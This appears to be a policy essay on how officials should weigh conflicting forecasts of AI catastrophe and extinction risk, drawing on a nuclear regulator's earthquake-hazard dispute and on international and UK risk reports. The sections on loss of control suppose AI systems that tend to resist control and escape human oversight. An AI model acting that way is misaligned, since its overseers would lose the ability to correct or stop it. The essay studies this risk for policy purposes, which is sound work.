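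A commenter on the same article objected that the slow scenario was ambitious because it included robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. If the 2026 survey kept that description, its 2% for slow progress applies to a world in which AI keeps advancing.

Officials therefore have to decide how much weight to give each scenario. Giving each of the two a 50% chance puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at about 6%, though averaging medians this way is only approximate. Recent evidence supports giving more weight to fast progress. In a survey in April and May 2026, the panel's experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of about three hours for Mythos before the survey closed.

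### Forecasts from four AI models

On 11 September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index that combines many benchmarks, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation each week. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

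| Median chance of a catastrophe | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused: AI models | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| AI-caused: LEAP experts | | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause: AI models | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Any cause: LEAP experts | | | 4.2% | 10% |

The models' median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe is three times the human experts' median for 2050 and about two and a half times for 2100. For 2050, the four models' median is 6%, and their forecasts range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two forecasts average 6%, so both must be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models are therefore fairly close together, while Opus 5 is below the human experts' median.

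Agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three people working separately, because two companies built all four models, largely from the same kinds of text. The models also search the web, where they can find the tournament's and the panel's results. Their 12.3% estimate for 2100 nearly matches the tournament experts' 12%. That may be a coincidence, but an official who counted the models as a third opinion alongside experts and superforecasters could be counting one of those groups twice.

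The dashboard can collect forecasts on many more questions than people have patience to answer, and update them whenever something changes. Each model's estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when it was conditional on AI capabilities six months later being at the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast. Human panels rarely answer such detailed questions every week. Still, consistent answers to many related questions could all be wrong in the same direction.

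### How well AI models forecast short-range questions

The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because of how well AI systems have done on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported an earlier round in which superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind.

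ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions concern series such as share prices or economic statistics, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on those by May 2026. Market questions come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment it uses to compare them with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable every month. It also notes that the margins of error overlap a good deal, so the results fit a tie better than a win for AI.

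Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes even the tie in *Not So Fast* (2026). It objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. It also argues that many of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are in effect dataset questions, and that few resemble the messy political problems clients bring. Finally, it suspects that GPT-4.5 copied market prices, because the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices when the benchmark showed them to it.

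Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but others have raised similar doubts. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. None reliably beat the market price the benchmark had shown them, and 442 did worse. A Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest. Copying the price would therefore have worked at least as well as almost anyone's judgement, so a high score on these questions is poor evidence of independent thinking by a person or a machine. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concluded that claims of parity had not yet faced tests strict enough to rule out luck or leaked answers. In one of those analyses, an AI system had a Brier score of 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, but the questions had already resolved when the system answered them.

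Even if the best AI systems match superforecasters on short-range questions, that result does not transfer straightforwardly to AIRO. None of the systems the institute named as matching superforecasters in July is among AIRO's four models, though those four are very capable and may do as well. More importantly, most ForecastBench questions have a market price or data series that gives a model a strong starting point, and nothing comparable exists for a catastrophe in 2100. AIRO's models may have superforecasters' skill on short-range questions, but their 12.3% is nearly six times the 2.13% that the tournament's superforecasters gave in 2022. Four years of news may explain part of the gap, but an official could hardly claim that forecasting skill alone leads to a particular number.

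### How a looser definition raises the figure

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reported much higher percentages in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. The group included corporate risk managers, academics, government policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Participants rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing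 weapons or copying themselves.

That is about 70 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% for roughly the same period, but the two surveys define catastrophe differently. In the MIT survey, an outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. Its death threshold is about 800 times lower than LEAP's, and an outcome could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their three thresholds may not be equivalent, since a permanent worldwide dictatorship is arguably closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

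They also report averages where LEAP reports medians. A few very worried participants can raise an average a long way. If nine people answer 1% and one answers 90%, the median is 1% and the average is 9.9%. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as real-world frequencies, or as showing that at least one of the 24 catastrophes is very likely, because the same event could count under several headings. When participants assumed that governments and companies would take practical, affordable precautions, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%.

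Their introduction shows how easily one group's estimate can be left out. It cites the tournament as finding that forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That was the AI experts' median, and the introduction does not give the superforecasters' 0.38% alongside it.

LEAP's question about a smaller harm event matches the MIT survey more closely because both use a $100 billion threshold. Both of LEAP's groups gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by their estimates of the chance that it happens by 2050, 62% for the experts and 70% for the superforecasters, gives about 16% and 18%. The comparison is loose because LEAP's event requires far fewer deaths and the MIT figure covers only one kind of risk. But at the $100 billion threshold, the 70-fold difference almost disappears, and so does the difference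 between experts and superforecasters.

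## How the US nuclear regulator handled two conflicting earthquake-hazard studies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a similar choice in the late 1980s, when it needed to know how often earthquakes would shake the nuclear power plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Large earthquakes are so rare there that scientists knew little about their causes, so any estimate had to rely heavily on expert judgment. The NRC commissioned one study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and recommended that the industry carry out another for comparison. A consortium of power companies paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to do it. Both studies' results came out in 1989 and differed widely for the same sites.

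### The gap in means and in medians

Each study produced hazard curves, which show how likely a site is each year to experience shaking above any given strength. *Analysis of Core Damage Frequency* (Lambright, Bohn and colleagues, 1990) used both sets of curves in the same model of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The mean estimate was that earthquakes would damage the reactor core about once in 13,000 years with Livermore's curves and about once in 324,000 years with EPRI's, a 25-fold difference. The mean estimate for core damage from fires was about once in 53,000 years. Earthquakes were therefore four times as great a threat as fires on Livermore's curves but a sixth as great on EPRI's, so which danger the plant's owner should tackle first depended on the choice of study.

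Hanks (1997) writes in *Imperfect science* that the two studies generally agreed on medians, while their means differed by a factor of 100 or more at several sites. In 1992 the US Department of Energy (DOE) compared the studies' median probabilities of shaking above 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. Livermore's median was 1.67 times EPRI's at the typical site.

The two studies thus roughly agreed about the middle of expert opinion but disagreed about the extremes, which affect a mean far more than a median. The ratio of the mean to the median grows with the strength of the shaking. Even in Livermore's later, revised results for the Beaver Valley plant, the mean is 2.7 times the median for weak shaking of about 0.05g and ten times for violent shaking of about 1g.

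### One expert in five

Livermore had asked 11 experts how often earthquakes occur in each zone and another five how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from them. EPRI had asked six teams of geoscientists about earthquake frequency, and its own analysts had estimated the shaking by combining several models. When DOE left out Livermore's fifth ground-motion expert, the typical ratio between the studies' medians fell from 1.67 to 1.06, so that one expert accounted for nearly all of the typical gap.

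Removing the most extreme answer will often bring two studies closer together, so this result does not prove the fifth expert wrong. But it does show how much the result from a panel of five can depend on the choice of one member. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) points out that an equal-weight average can produce a figure that nobody on the panel would accept as representing the field, including the expert whose answer had the most effect on it.

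### How Livermore asked the question

A less obvious cause was the form of the questions. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes happen in a zone with the Gutenberg–Richter relationship:

log *N* = *a* − *b* × *m*

Here *N* is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude *m* or more, *a* sets the overall level of activity, and *b* sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. In the 1980s, Livermore used questionnaires to ask each expert for *a*, *b* and the uncertainty in both.

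Suppose an expert's best estimates are *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. The zone then has a magnitude 4 earthquake about once in ten years and a magnitude 7 about once in 10,000 years. The expert also thinks *b* might be as low as 0.8. If an analyst lowers *b* to 0.8 and keeps *a* at 3, magnitude 7 earthquakes become 25 times as frequent. But magnitude 4 earthquakes then happen more than once every two years, which the records would rule out. To keep magnitude 4 earthquakes at one in ten years, *a* has to fall to 2.2, and magnitude 7 earthquakes become only four times as frequent. An analyst who treats the two uncertainties as unrelated will therefore greatly exaggerate how likely the expert thinks very frequent large earthquakes are.

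In 1992 and 1993, Livermore questioned its experts again, this time interviewing the earthquake-frequency experts in person. It showed them curves based on recorded earthquakes and asked directly how often earthquakes of two particular magnitudes would happen. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) reported that the experts' preferred values hardly changed but every expert's uncertainty fell. These changes, together with new answers on ground motion, reduced the mean probability of shaking above 0.2g by a factor of 5 to 30, which brought Livermore's results closer to EPRI's.

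On their own, the new answers about earthquake frequency cut the means by a factor of about five. Since the experts had barely changed their best estimates, most of that reduction must have come from asking better questions. The ground-motion answers are harder to interpret because Livermore also briefed those experts on recent research. The revision weakens the suspicion that EPRI's estimates were lower only because power companies had paid for them, since the regulator's own contractor had now lowered its estimates.

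The question's wording also affected the public's answers in the tournament, but nobody had records like these to show which version worked better.

### What the regulator did in the meantime

In its 1990 assessment of severe accidents at five plants, the NRC ran the earthquake analysis for Peach Bottom and for the Surry plant in Virginia once with each set of curves and reported the results separately. It called both methods "fundamentally sound" and did not choose between them. It also warned that a few high values can dominate the mean when a distribution spans several orders of magnitude, and said readers should check whether a conclusion drawn from the mean holds for the whole distribution.

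DOE wanted a single figure for its own facilities. It started from the medians, because they were more stable, and multiplied them by a correction factor to approximate a mean. It called this an interim solution and expected later work to show that the true means were lower.

The NRC planned to use Livermore's revised estimates in future licensing decisions. EPRI's *Program on Technology Innovation* (2005) notes that the NRC's guide for new plants still based its earthquake requirements on results published in 1989 and 1994. A regulator could evidently keep working for years without settling which study was right, though it helped that the NRC could send one set of experts back to improve their answers.

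### The committee's finding about procedure

In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, chaired by Robert Budnitz. Some of those involved wanted it to decide between the two studies, but the committee declined and wrote guidance for future studies instead. In its 1997 report, the committee said its most important conclusion was that differences between such studies come from procedure, not from technical disagreements about earthquakes.

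This conclusion goes further than the committee's own evidence. Budnitz and colleagues write elsewhere in the report that nobody had found a fully satisfactory explanation for the gap between the two studies, and that they had not searched the studies for errors. Livermore's second round of interviews supports the conclusion better, at least for the part of the gap that it closed.

The committee mainly criticized earlier studies for spreading responsibility so widely that nobody was clearly accountable for the result, for having experts debate too little face to face, and for leaving some experts feeling disconnected from the final figures. Analysts had also often decided to give every expert equal weight before they knew whether that would be reasonable.

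### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

To fix this, the committee gave people separate jobs. A proponent argues for a particular hypothesis, as scientists normally do. An evaluator listens to the proponents, questions their evidence, and judges how credible each hypothesis is. A resource expert supplies knowledge of a particular set of data, such as a map of nearby faults. The same person can do more than one of these jobs, but not at the same time.

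An integrator then takes responsibility for the final distribution and has to explain and defend it. Budnitz and colleagues rule out studies in which an analyst merely collects other people's answers and runs the calculation. The integrator aims to represent the range of views that informed specialists would hold, with a weight on each, rather than decide which scientist is right.

The committee set out four levels of effort:

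1. The integrator works from published research and experience.
2. The integrator also contacts the researchers behind the main hypotheses.
3. The integrator brings those researchers together to debate.
4. A panel of evaluators makes its own assessments, and a small team leads the discussion and combines the results.

At the fourth level, each evaluator gives two estimates. The first is their own, with its uncertainty. The second is what they think the whole community of specialists would conclude if it had seen the same evidence and taken part in the same discussions. Budnitz and colleagues expected evaluators to agree much more easily on the second. In their trial workshops, experts chose different ground-motion models when they could pick only one, but gave very similar answers when they could divide their confidence among all the models.

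The second answer also gives the team a way to handle outliers. In one earlier study, an expert assigned a 100% probability to earthquakes of the highest possible intensity throughout the north-western United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this opinion a fifth of the total weight. If the expert agreed that only one specialist in a hundred would share it, the team could justify giving it a hundredth.

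This rule could suppress the view of a lone expert who turned out to be right. The committee reduces this risk by calling an expert an "outlier" only if they cannot support an unusual view with solid data or reasoning. But the team and the other panel members decide whether the reasoning is solid, and they may all have overlooked the same thing.

Another weakness of the report was that, as the committee admitted, nobody had yet fully carried out its version of a level 4 study. The committee would judge the method successful if separate groups using it got results that overlapped within their stated uncertainty. That would show that the method was consistent, but not that it was accurate, because two groups can agree and both be wrong.

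### From the 1997 report to current guidance

The committee's approach nevertheless became standard. Federal rules require anyone choosing the earthquake that a nuclear plant must withstand to account for the uncertainty in that choice, and the NRC presents the 1997 report as a response to this requirement. USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009) reviews what analysts had learned from completed studies at the two highest levels. In more recent guidance, the NRC traces the process to the disagreement between the two 1980s studies and sets out the same four levels.

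In 2012, 23 years after the conflicting results came out, EPRI, DOE and the NRC published a joint model of where earthquakes in the central and eastern United States come from. According to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*, they spent four years on it, and it replaced the models that industry and government had used since the late 1980s. The NRC asked plants to use it to reassess their earthquake hazards.

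### What an AI panel could borrow

The rule that an official panel on AI could most easily borrow is that someone must take responsibility for the judgment. The tournament's organisers published the medians of two groups but presented neither as their own assessment of the risk. If a government adopts 0.38% or 3%, it should name the people who decided that this figure represents informed opinion and have them publish their reasons. Budnitz and colleagues thought a level 4 study would usually need two or three leaders, including a specialist in the subject and someone trained in eliciting probabilities from experts.

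Separating the jobs would also help officials use testimony from AI companies. Hubinger acted as a resource expert when he disclosed the state of Anthropic's alignment plans, but was closer to a proponent when he gave his estimate of the risk. A panel could rely on the disclosure and still ask evaluators to test the estimate against other people's arguments.

The 2023 project does not show that the committee's method would fail on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute chose participants for their opposing views, which made them more like proponents than evaluators. It also asked for their own estimates, not for a distribution representing all informed opinion. The tournament came closer by asking each participant to predict the two groups' estimates. But participants were predicting what each group actually believed, while the committee wanted to know what a whole field would believe if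 everyone had seen the same evidence.

Using a distribution instead of choosing one estimate would also suit AI extinction risk, because it could show that some informed people put the risk near zero and others above 10%. The earthquake case can't settle how to calculate that distribution or whether to publish it alongside the separate estimates.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Livermore could show its earthquake experts 30 to 40 years of instrument readings and about 300 years of historical records, and the experts could use the Gutenberg–Richter relationship to reason from common small earthquakes to rare large ones. These data did not settle everything, since several of the two studies' ground-motion models fitted measurements from the eastern United States, according to DOE. But analysts could at least use the data to identify an answer that implied far too many small earthquakes.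 Nobody knows of a similar relationship between small AI accidents and human extinction, so a panel could not check an estimate of 3% or 0.38% in this way.

The earthquake experts also shared a model of the hazard:

yearly rate of strong shaking = sum over all sources of (earthquakes per year × share of them that shake the site strongly)

They accepted this formula but disagreed about what to put into it. Livermore could therefore replace one set of answers, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the result changed. The two sides in the AI debate have no such formula. Participants in the 2023 project disagreed about whether to multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction or those of the steps to survival. An integrator would have to choose between these approaches, or weight them, before starting any common calculation.

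For AI extinction, it is also unclear whose views the distribution should represent. The earthquake committee could assume that the informed community was mainly earth scientists. The community for AI extinction might include machine-learning researchers, superforecasters, and specialists in war or disease. An integrator who defined it as AI researchers would probably get a higher estimate than one who defined it as superforecasters, so the integrator would still face the choice between the two groups when deciding whom to include.

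The committee's treatment of outliers would also help less with the tournament's estimates. The earthquake studies' medians were already close, and leaving out one expert made them nearly equal. The tournament's medians were much further apart and came from larger groups, so leaving out the most extreme person in either group would hardly change its median.

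## What official assessments of AI risk have done with the numbers

The US nuclear regulator had to decide how to use two sets of probabilities. Bodies that assess AI for governments mostly review other people's research, so they can also decide whether to give a probability. One of them has published superforecasters' and experts' estimates side by side on a question about the speed of AI progress, but its summary of the risk that people lose control of AI contains no percentage.

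### Two estimates side by side

World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the resulting assessment, came out in February. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for the text, as the earthquake committee thought somebody should. But the writers set out to summarise existing research, whereas that committee's integrator would combine informed opinion into one distribution.

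This edition adds forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Bengio explains that they are meant to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. In one of the more specific forecasts, experts expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

One question was whether AI developers would soon make as much progress in two years as they had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Bengio and colleagues briefly explain who superforecasters are and report both figures, without averaging them or recommending one. The experts' figure is two and a half times the superforecasters', compared with eight times on extinction.

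The passage has two faults. It describes the superforecasters' estimate as "only 8%", which could suggest that this estimate is the outlier, and it doesn't say which forecasters raised their estimates to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They were presumably the superforecasters, since the experts had already said 20%. If so, a single development that an official could watch for would more than double the superforecasters' estimate. Participants in the 2023 project struggled to find cruxes of this sort.

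### How the 2026 report describes loss of control

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Their executive summary states that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas. Later they tell policymakers to prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". They also caution that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

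Bengio and colleagues give reasons for the uncertainty. Researchers have few detailed accounts of how loss of control would come about, and few estimates of how the relevant abilities will develop. Models have shown some of these abilities in laboratory tests, usually in crude forms, but a real loss of control would require them to combine several over a long period. Nobody knows how far the test results apply to more capable systems.

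These are good reasons for a wide range, but according to the report, governments started it so that institutions could act on the risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". An institution can't do that if all it knows about the likelihood is that it is uncertain. It has to supply its own number, even if nobody writes it down.

The writers do supply something that the two sides in the tournament lacked, a common way to break the problem down. Loss of control requires AI systems that are capable of it, a tendency to use those capabilities against people's intentions, and surroundings that give them the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues do not turn this into a calculation, but an analyst could write it as

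chance of loss of control = chance that systems become capable × chance that capable systems tend to resist control × chance that their surroundings let them succeed

with each chance estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Invented values of 50%, 10% and 20% give 1%. If a government halved the last factor by keeping AI systems away from power grids and limiting what they may do without permission, the result would fall to 0.5%. A minister could judge whether a rule halves that factor without settling the other two. But the minister would still need the total to decide whether the rule is worth the benefits it gives up, a trade-off that the writers mention.

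The report's statement about current systems also needs a date, because it relies on evidence published before December 2025. At that time, leading models could complete software tasks of about half an hour with 80% success, and that length was doubling every seven months. At that pace, models would have reached three hours around the middle of 2027, but METR measured about three hours for Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026. A minister who reads the report in December 2026 should therefore not assume that its description of "current systems" still holds, although METR's measurement does not show that models can now escape control.

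### Whether "experts differ" covers the range of opinion

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described expert disagreement largely as a matter of timing. Some experts thought that further risks from AI were decades away, and others thought that AI could seriously endanger the public within a few years. That description covers many kinds of risk. Applied to extinction alone, it would leave out people who expect advanced AI this century but think it very unlikely to kill everyone. The typical superforecaster in the tournament held roughly that view, expecting advanced AI by 2060 and putting the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%.

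The phrase "vary widely" is more accurate but less informative. It would be true if experts' estimates ran from 5% to 50%, which would mean that every expert considered the danger large by the standards of public safety. It would also be true if they ran from one in a million to 50%, which would mean that some experts considered the danger negligible.

Superforecasters aren't AI experts, so a writer can truthfully say that experts disagree without including superforecasters. Leaving them out probably has little effect on the ends of the range, because some specialists also give very low estimates. Two of the 11 sceptics in the 2023 project were domain experts, and both had put the risk below 1%. But adding superforecasters to a group of AI experts like the tournament's would lower the median, perhaps by a lot. A minister told only that experts disagree wouldn't learn this. They might imagine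 two camps of equal size, or a large majority with a few dissenters, and either guess could be wrong.

The writing group for the 2026 edition was familiar with superforecasters. It quoted them on the speed of progress, and one member, Rose Hadshar, had earlier written up the tournament's results. The tournament's figures would not have directly answered the group's question about loss of control, because the tournament asked about deaths, and people could lose control of AI and survive. Officials who want superforecasters' and experts' views on loss of control would have to commission a new question that defines it precisely.

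### The UN panel's first report

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second international body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve until February 2029 and will report every year, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political.

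That mandate neither requires nor rules out a probability. Estimating a risk is a scientific task even when the evidence is poor, so the panel could publish estimates from several groups and leave governments to make the political decisions about how much risk to accept and what to do about it.

The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July and expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The panel's main warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities. According to beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*, the panel also says that governments need evidence to regulate AI well but may lose the chance to act before clear evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues call much the same problem the "evidence dilemma" and add that governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures.

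The warning is a good argument against waiting for certainty. It is less useful for deciding how much to do, because it applies equally to a 0.38% risk and a 3% risk, and a government might sacrifice far more to reduce the second. An annual report would be a good way to track estimates, provided the panel asked the same people the same questions each year. Otherwise the figures might change only because different people answered, as probably happened between the tournament and LEAP, the later panel of AI experts.

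### The thirty years that Congress asked about

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND prepared the assessment. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) explain that a global catastrophic risk is one that could significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide, and an existential risk is one that could cause human extinction.

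Congress asked about a 30-year period, which the tournament's estimates for 2050 match much more closely than the familiar ones for 2100. The experts' median for extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, but 37 times for 2050, because the superforecasters placed a much larger share of the risk after 2050.

RAND's chapter on AI has separate headings for nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, the disruption of social and economic systems, and "global human disempowerment". This is useful for assigning work, since different officials deal with pandemics and power grids. It also makes a single figure for AI harder to interpret because, as LEAP's experts pointed out, the dangers overlap.

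### Why AI has no likelihood band in the UK guide

On 14 July 2026 the British government published a new edition of its risk register, the *National Risk Register 2026*, for businesses, voluntary organisations and others who prepare for emergencies. It is the public version of a classified assessment. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a lead department estimates the likelihood and impact of each risk, and a panel of specialists with an independent chair reviews the result.

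The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a register of 95 risks and scenarios. The register uses the same five likelihood bands as the 2023 edition. Officials estimate the chance of malicious acts over two years instead of five, because such threats change faster. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen is in the 5% to 25% band and has the highest impact score, "catastrophic".

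AI has no such band in the guide. The government classes it as a chronic risk, which gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life, rather than an acute risk, which is an event that needs an emergency response. It therefore assesses AI by a different method. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, explains that traditional assessments based on probability work less well for chronic risks because these risks are "systemic and enduring".

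This reason fits some effects of AI much better than others. A probability that AI will affect employment would not be useful, because the effect will be gradual. But a sudden loss of control, or an attack that kills a tenth of humanity, would happen at a particular time. Such an event seems to count as acute under the government's own definitions, and forecasters can estimate its probability if it is defined well enough. Because the government classes AI as a chronic risk, it gives no separate likelihood for AI's most extreme possible consequences.

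The analysis covers 26 chronic risks. Its chapter on AI discusses biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, and notes that AI might help people design biological weapons. It lists how many jobs AI will displace and the possibility of an arms race among the long-term uncertainties. It mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. The analysis also advises organisations that hold their own workshops on the future to consider improbable ideas, but to watch for discussions that become too utopian or dystopian, because the future will probably be mixed. This advice is sensible for a business planning its next ten years, but a workshop that follows it is unlikely to spend long on extinction.

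The government does treat loss of control as a risk. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include it. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). He gave no likelihood for them. The head of the security service MI5 had also raised the possibility of AI systems evading human control in October 2025, in remarks that the House of Lords Library quotes. He said he would choose his words carefully because of "the risk of hype and scaremongering", and that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

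The register also excludes highly unlikely extremes for every danger, not only AI. Officials plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible. For the unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill. Biologists can imagine a worse pandemic, and its omission from the register does not mean that officials think it impossible.

A more basic obstacle is that the government has not said publicly what it would be measuring. Asked how the science department defines loss of control and whether other departments share the definition, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that many experts take the possibility seriously and described the research the government supports, but gave no definition (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Officials can't put loss of control in a band until they agree on a definition, whichever forecasters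 they trust.

### What a minister could do with each form of words

The statement that many experts take a risk seriously is enough to justify research. Narayan cites a programme that will distribute up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems aligned with people's goals. Such a programme would be worthwhile on either group's estimate if it lowered the risk even slightly. But a minister can't use the statement to decide whether to spend £27 million or £27 billion. Ministers on opposing sides can also both cite it, one stressing that experts are worried and the other that experts disagree.

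Scenarios instead help test whether a policy would fail if AI developed unexpectedly. Bengio and colleagues present four from the OECD for 2030. In the first, progress stalls, and AI still needs a lot of human help with longer tasks. In the second, progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, progress continues, and AI can do many computer-based jobs that take a person a month. In the last, progress accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at intellectual work. Regulating models by the computing power used to train them might work in the second scenario but fail in the last, if developers learn to build equally capable models with far less.

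The OECD calls all four scenarios plausible but gives no probabilities. This makes it hard for a minister with a limited budget to set priorities, because "plausible" could mean 5% or 60%. The probability given to each scenario matters because LEAP's experts thought an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress.

A minister who has both estimates can check whether the disagreement matters. Suppose an emergency plan costs £10 million and is useful only if AI progress speeds up as sharply as the forecasters were asked to imagine. The experts put the chance of that at 20%, so by their estimate the plan is worth its cost if it would then prevent more than £50 million of damage. The superforecasters put the chance at 8%, which raises the threshold to £125 million. If officials expect the plan to prevent £1 billion of damage, they can go ahead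 without deciding which group is right. If they expect it to prevent £80 million, the plan is worth its cost only on the experts' estimate, and it is worth paying for better evidence.

Of these forms, only a likelihood band lets a minister compare AI directly with floods and pandemics. But it would hide much of the disagreement between the groups, as the medians from the tournament and LEAP show.

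| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | Experts | Register band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 (tournament) | 0.0001% | 0.02% | Under 0.2% for both |
| Catastrophe by 2030 (tournament) | 0.01% | 0.35% | Under 0.2%; 0.2% to 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2030 (LEAP) | | 0.3% | 0.2% to 1% |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031 (LEAP) | about 18% | about 16% | 5% to 25% for both |

The forecast periods do not exactly match the register's five years, and the forecasts cover the whole world, while the register covers threats to the UK and its interests. Still, the superforecasters' and experts' estimates for extinction fall in the same likelihood band, although they differ by a factor of 200, and their estimates for catastrophe are one band apart. The two groups agree almost exactly on the smaller event. Their estimates put it in the same band as the next pandemic, though the event's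 minimum death toll is far lower. Officials could define a British version of this event, ask both groups about it and enter it in the register without first resolving the dispute about extinction.

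## Whether an official body should defer to one group

An official who does need a figure for extinction risk could defer to one group, adopting its estimate because of who gave it. This would spare the official from judging arguments that take months to learn. But it also means ignoring the other group completely, and evidence that one group is better is not enough to justify that. A patient may trust a specialist over a family doctor and still want the specialist to hear about an allergy that only the family doctor knows of. Similarly, an official can safely ignore one group only if the other group's estimate already reflects everything useful that the ignored group knows.

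### When a second opinion adds nothing

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who has to choose between experts who disagree, without the time or training to become one. Part of the answer is a rule for when another opinion is worth having. Suppose that an expert, X, believes a claim H, and that a second expert, Y, agrees. By Bayes' rule, the layperson should multiply the odds of H by two fractions:

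(chance that X believes H if it is true ÷ chance that X believes H if it is false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if H is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if H is false)

If X is three times as likely to believe H when H is true as when it is false, and Y is just as reliable and judges independently, then the odds of H rise ninefold when both believe it. If Y copies X, Y will agree with X whether or not H is true, so the odds rise only threefold. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y repeats X's opinion only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not H is true.

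The same reasoning gives a condition for deference when two groups disagree. Suppose an official starts from the superforecasters' 0.38% and then learns that the experts' median is 3%. The official should calculate

odds after = odds before × (chance that the experts say 3% if AI will cause extinction ÷ chance that they say 3% if it will not)

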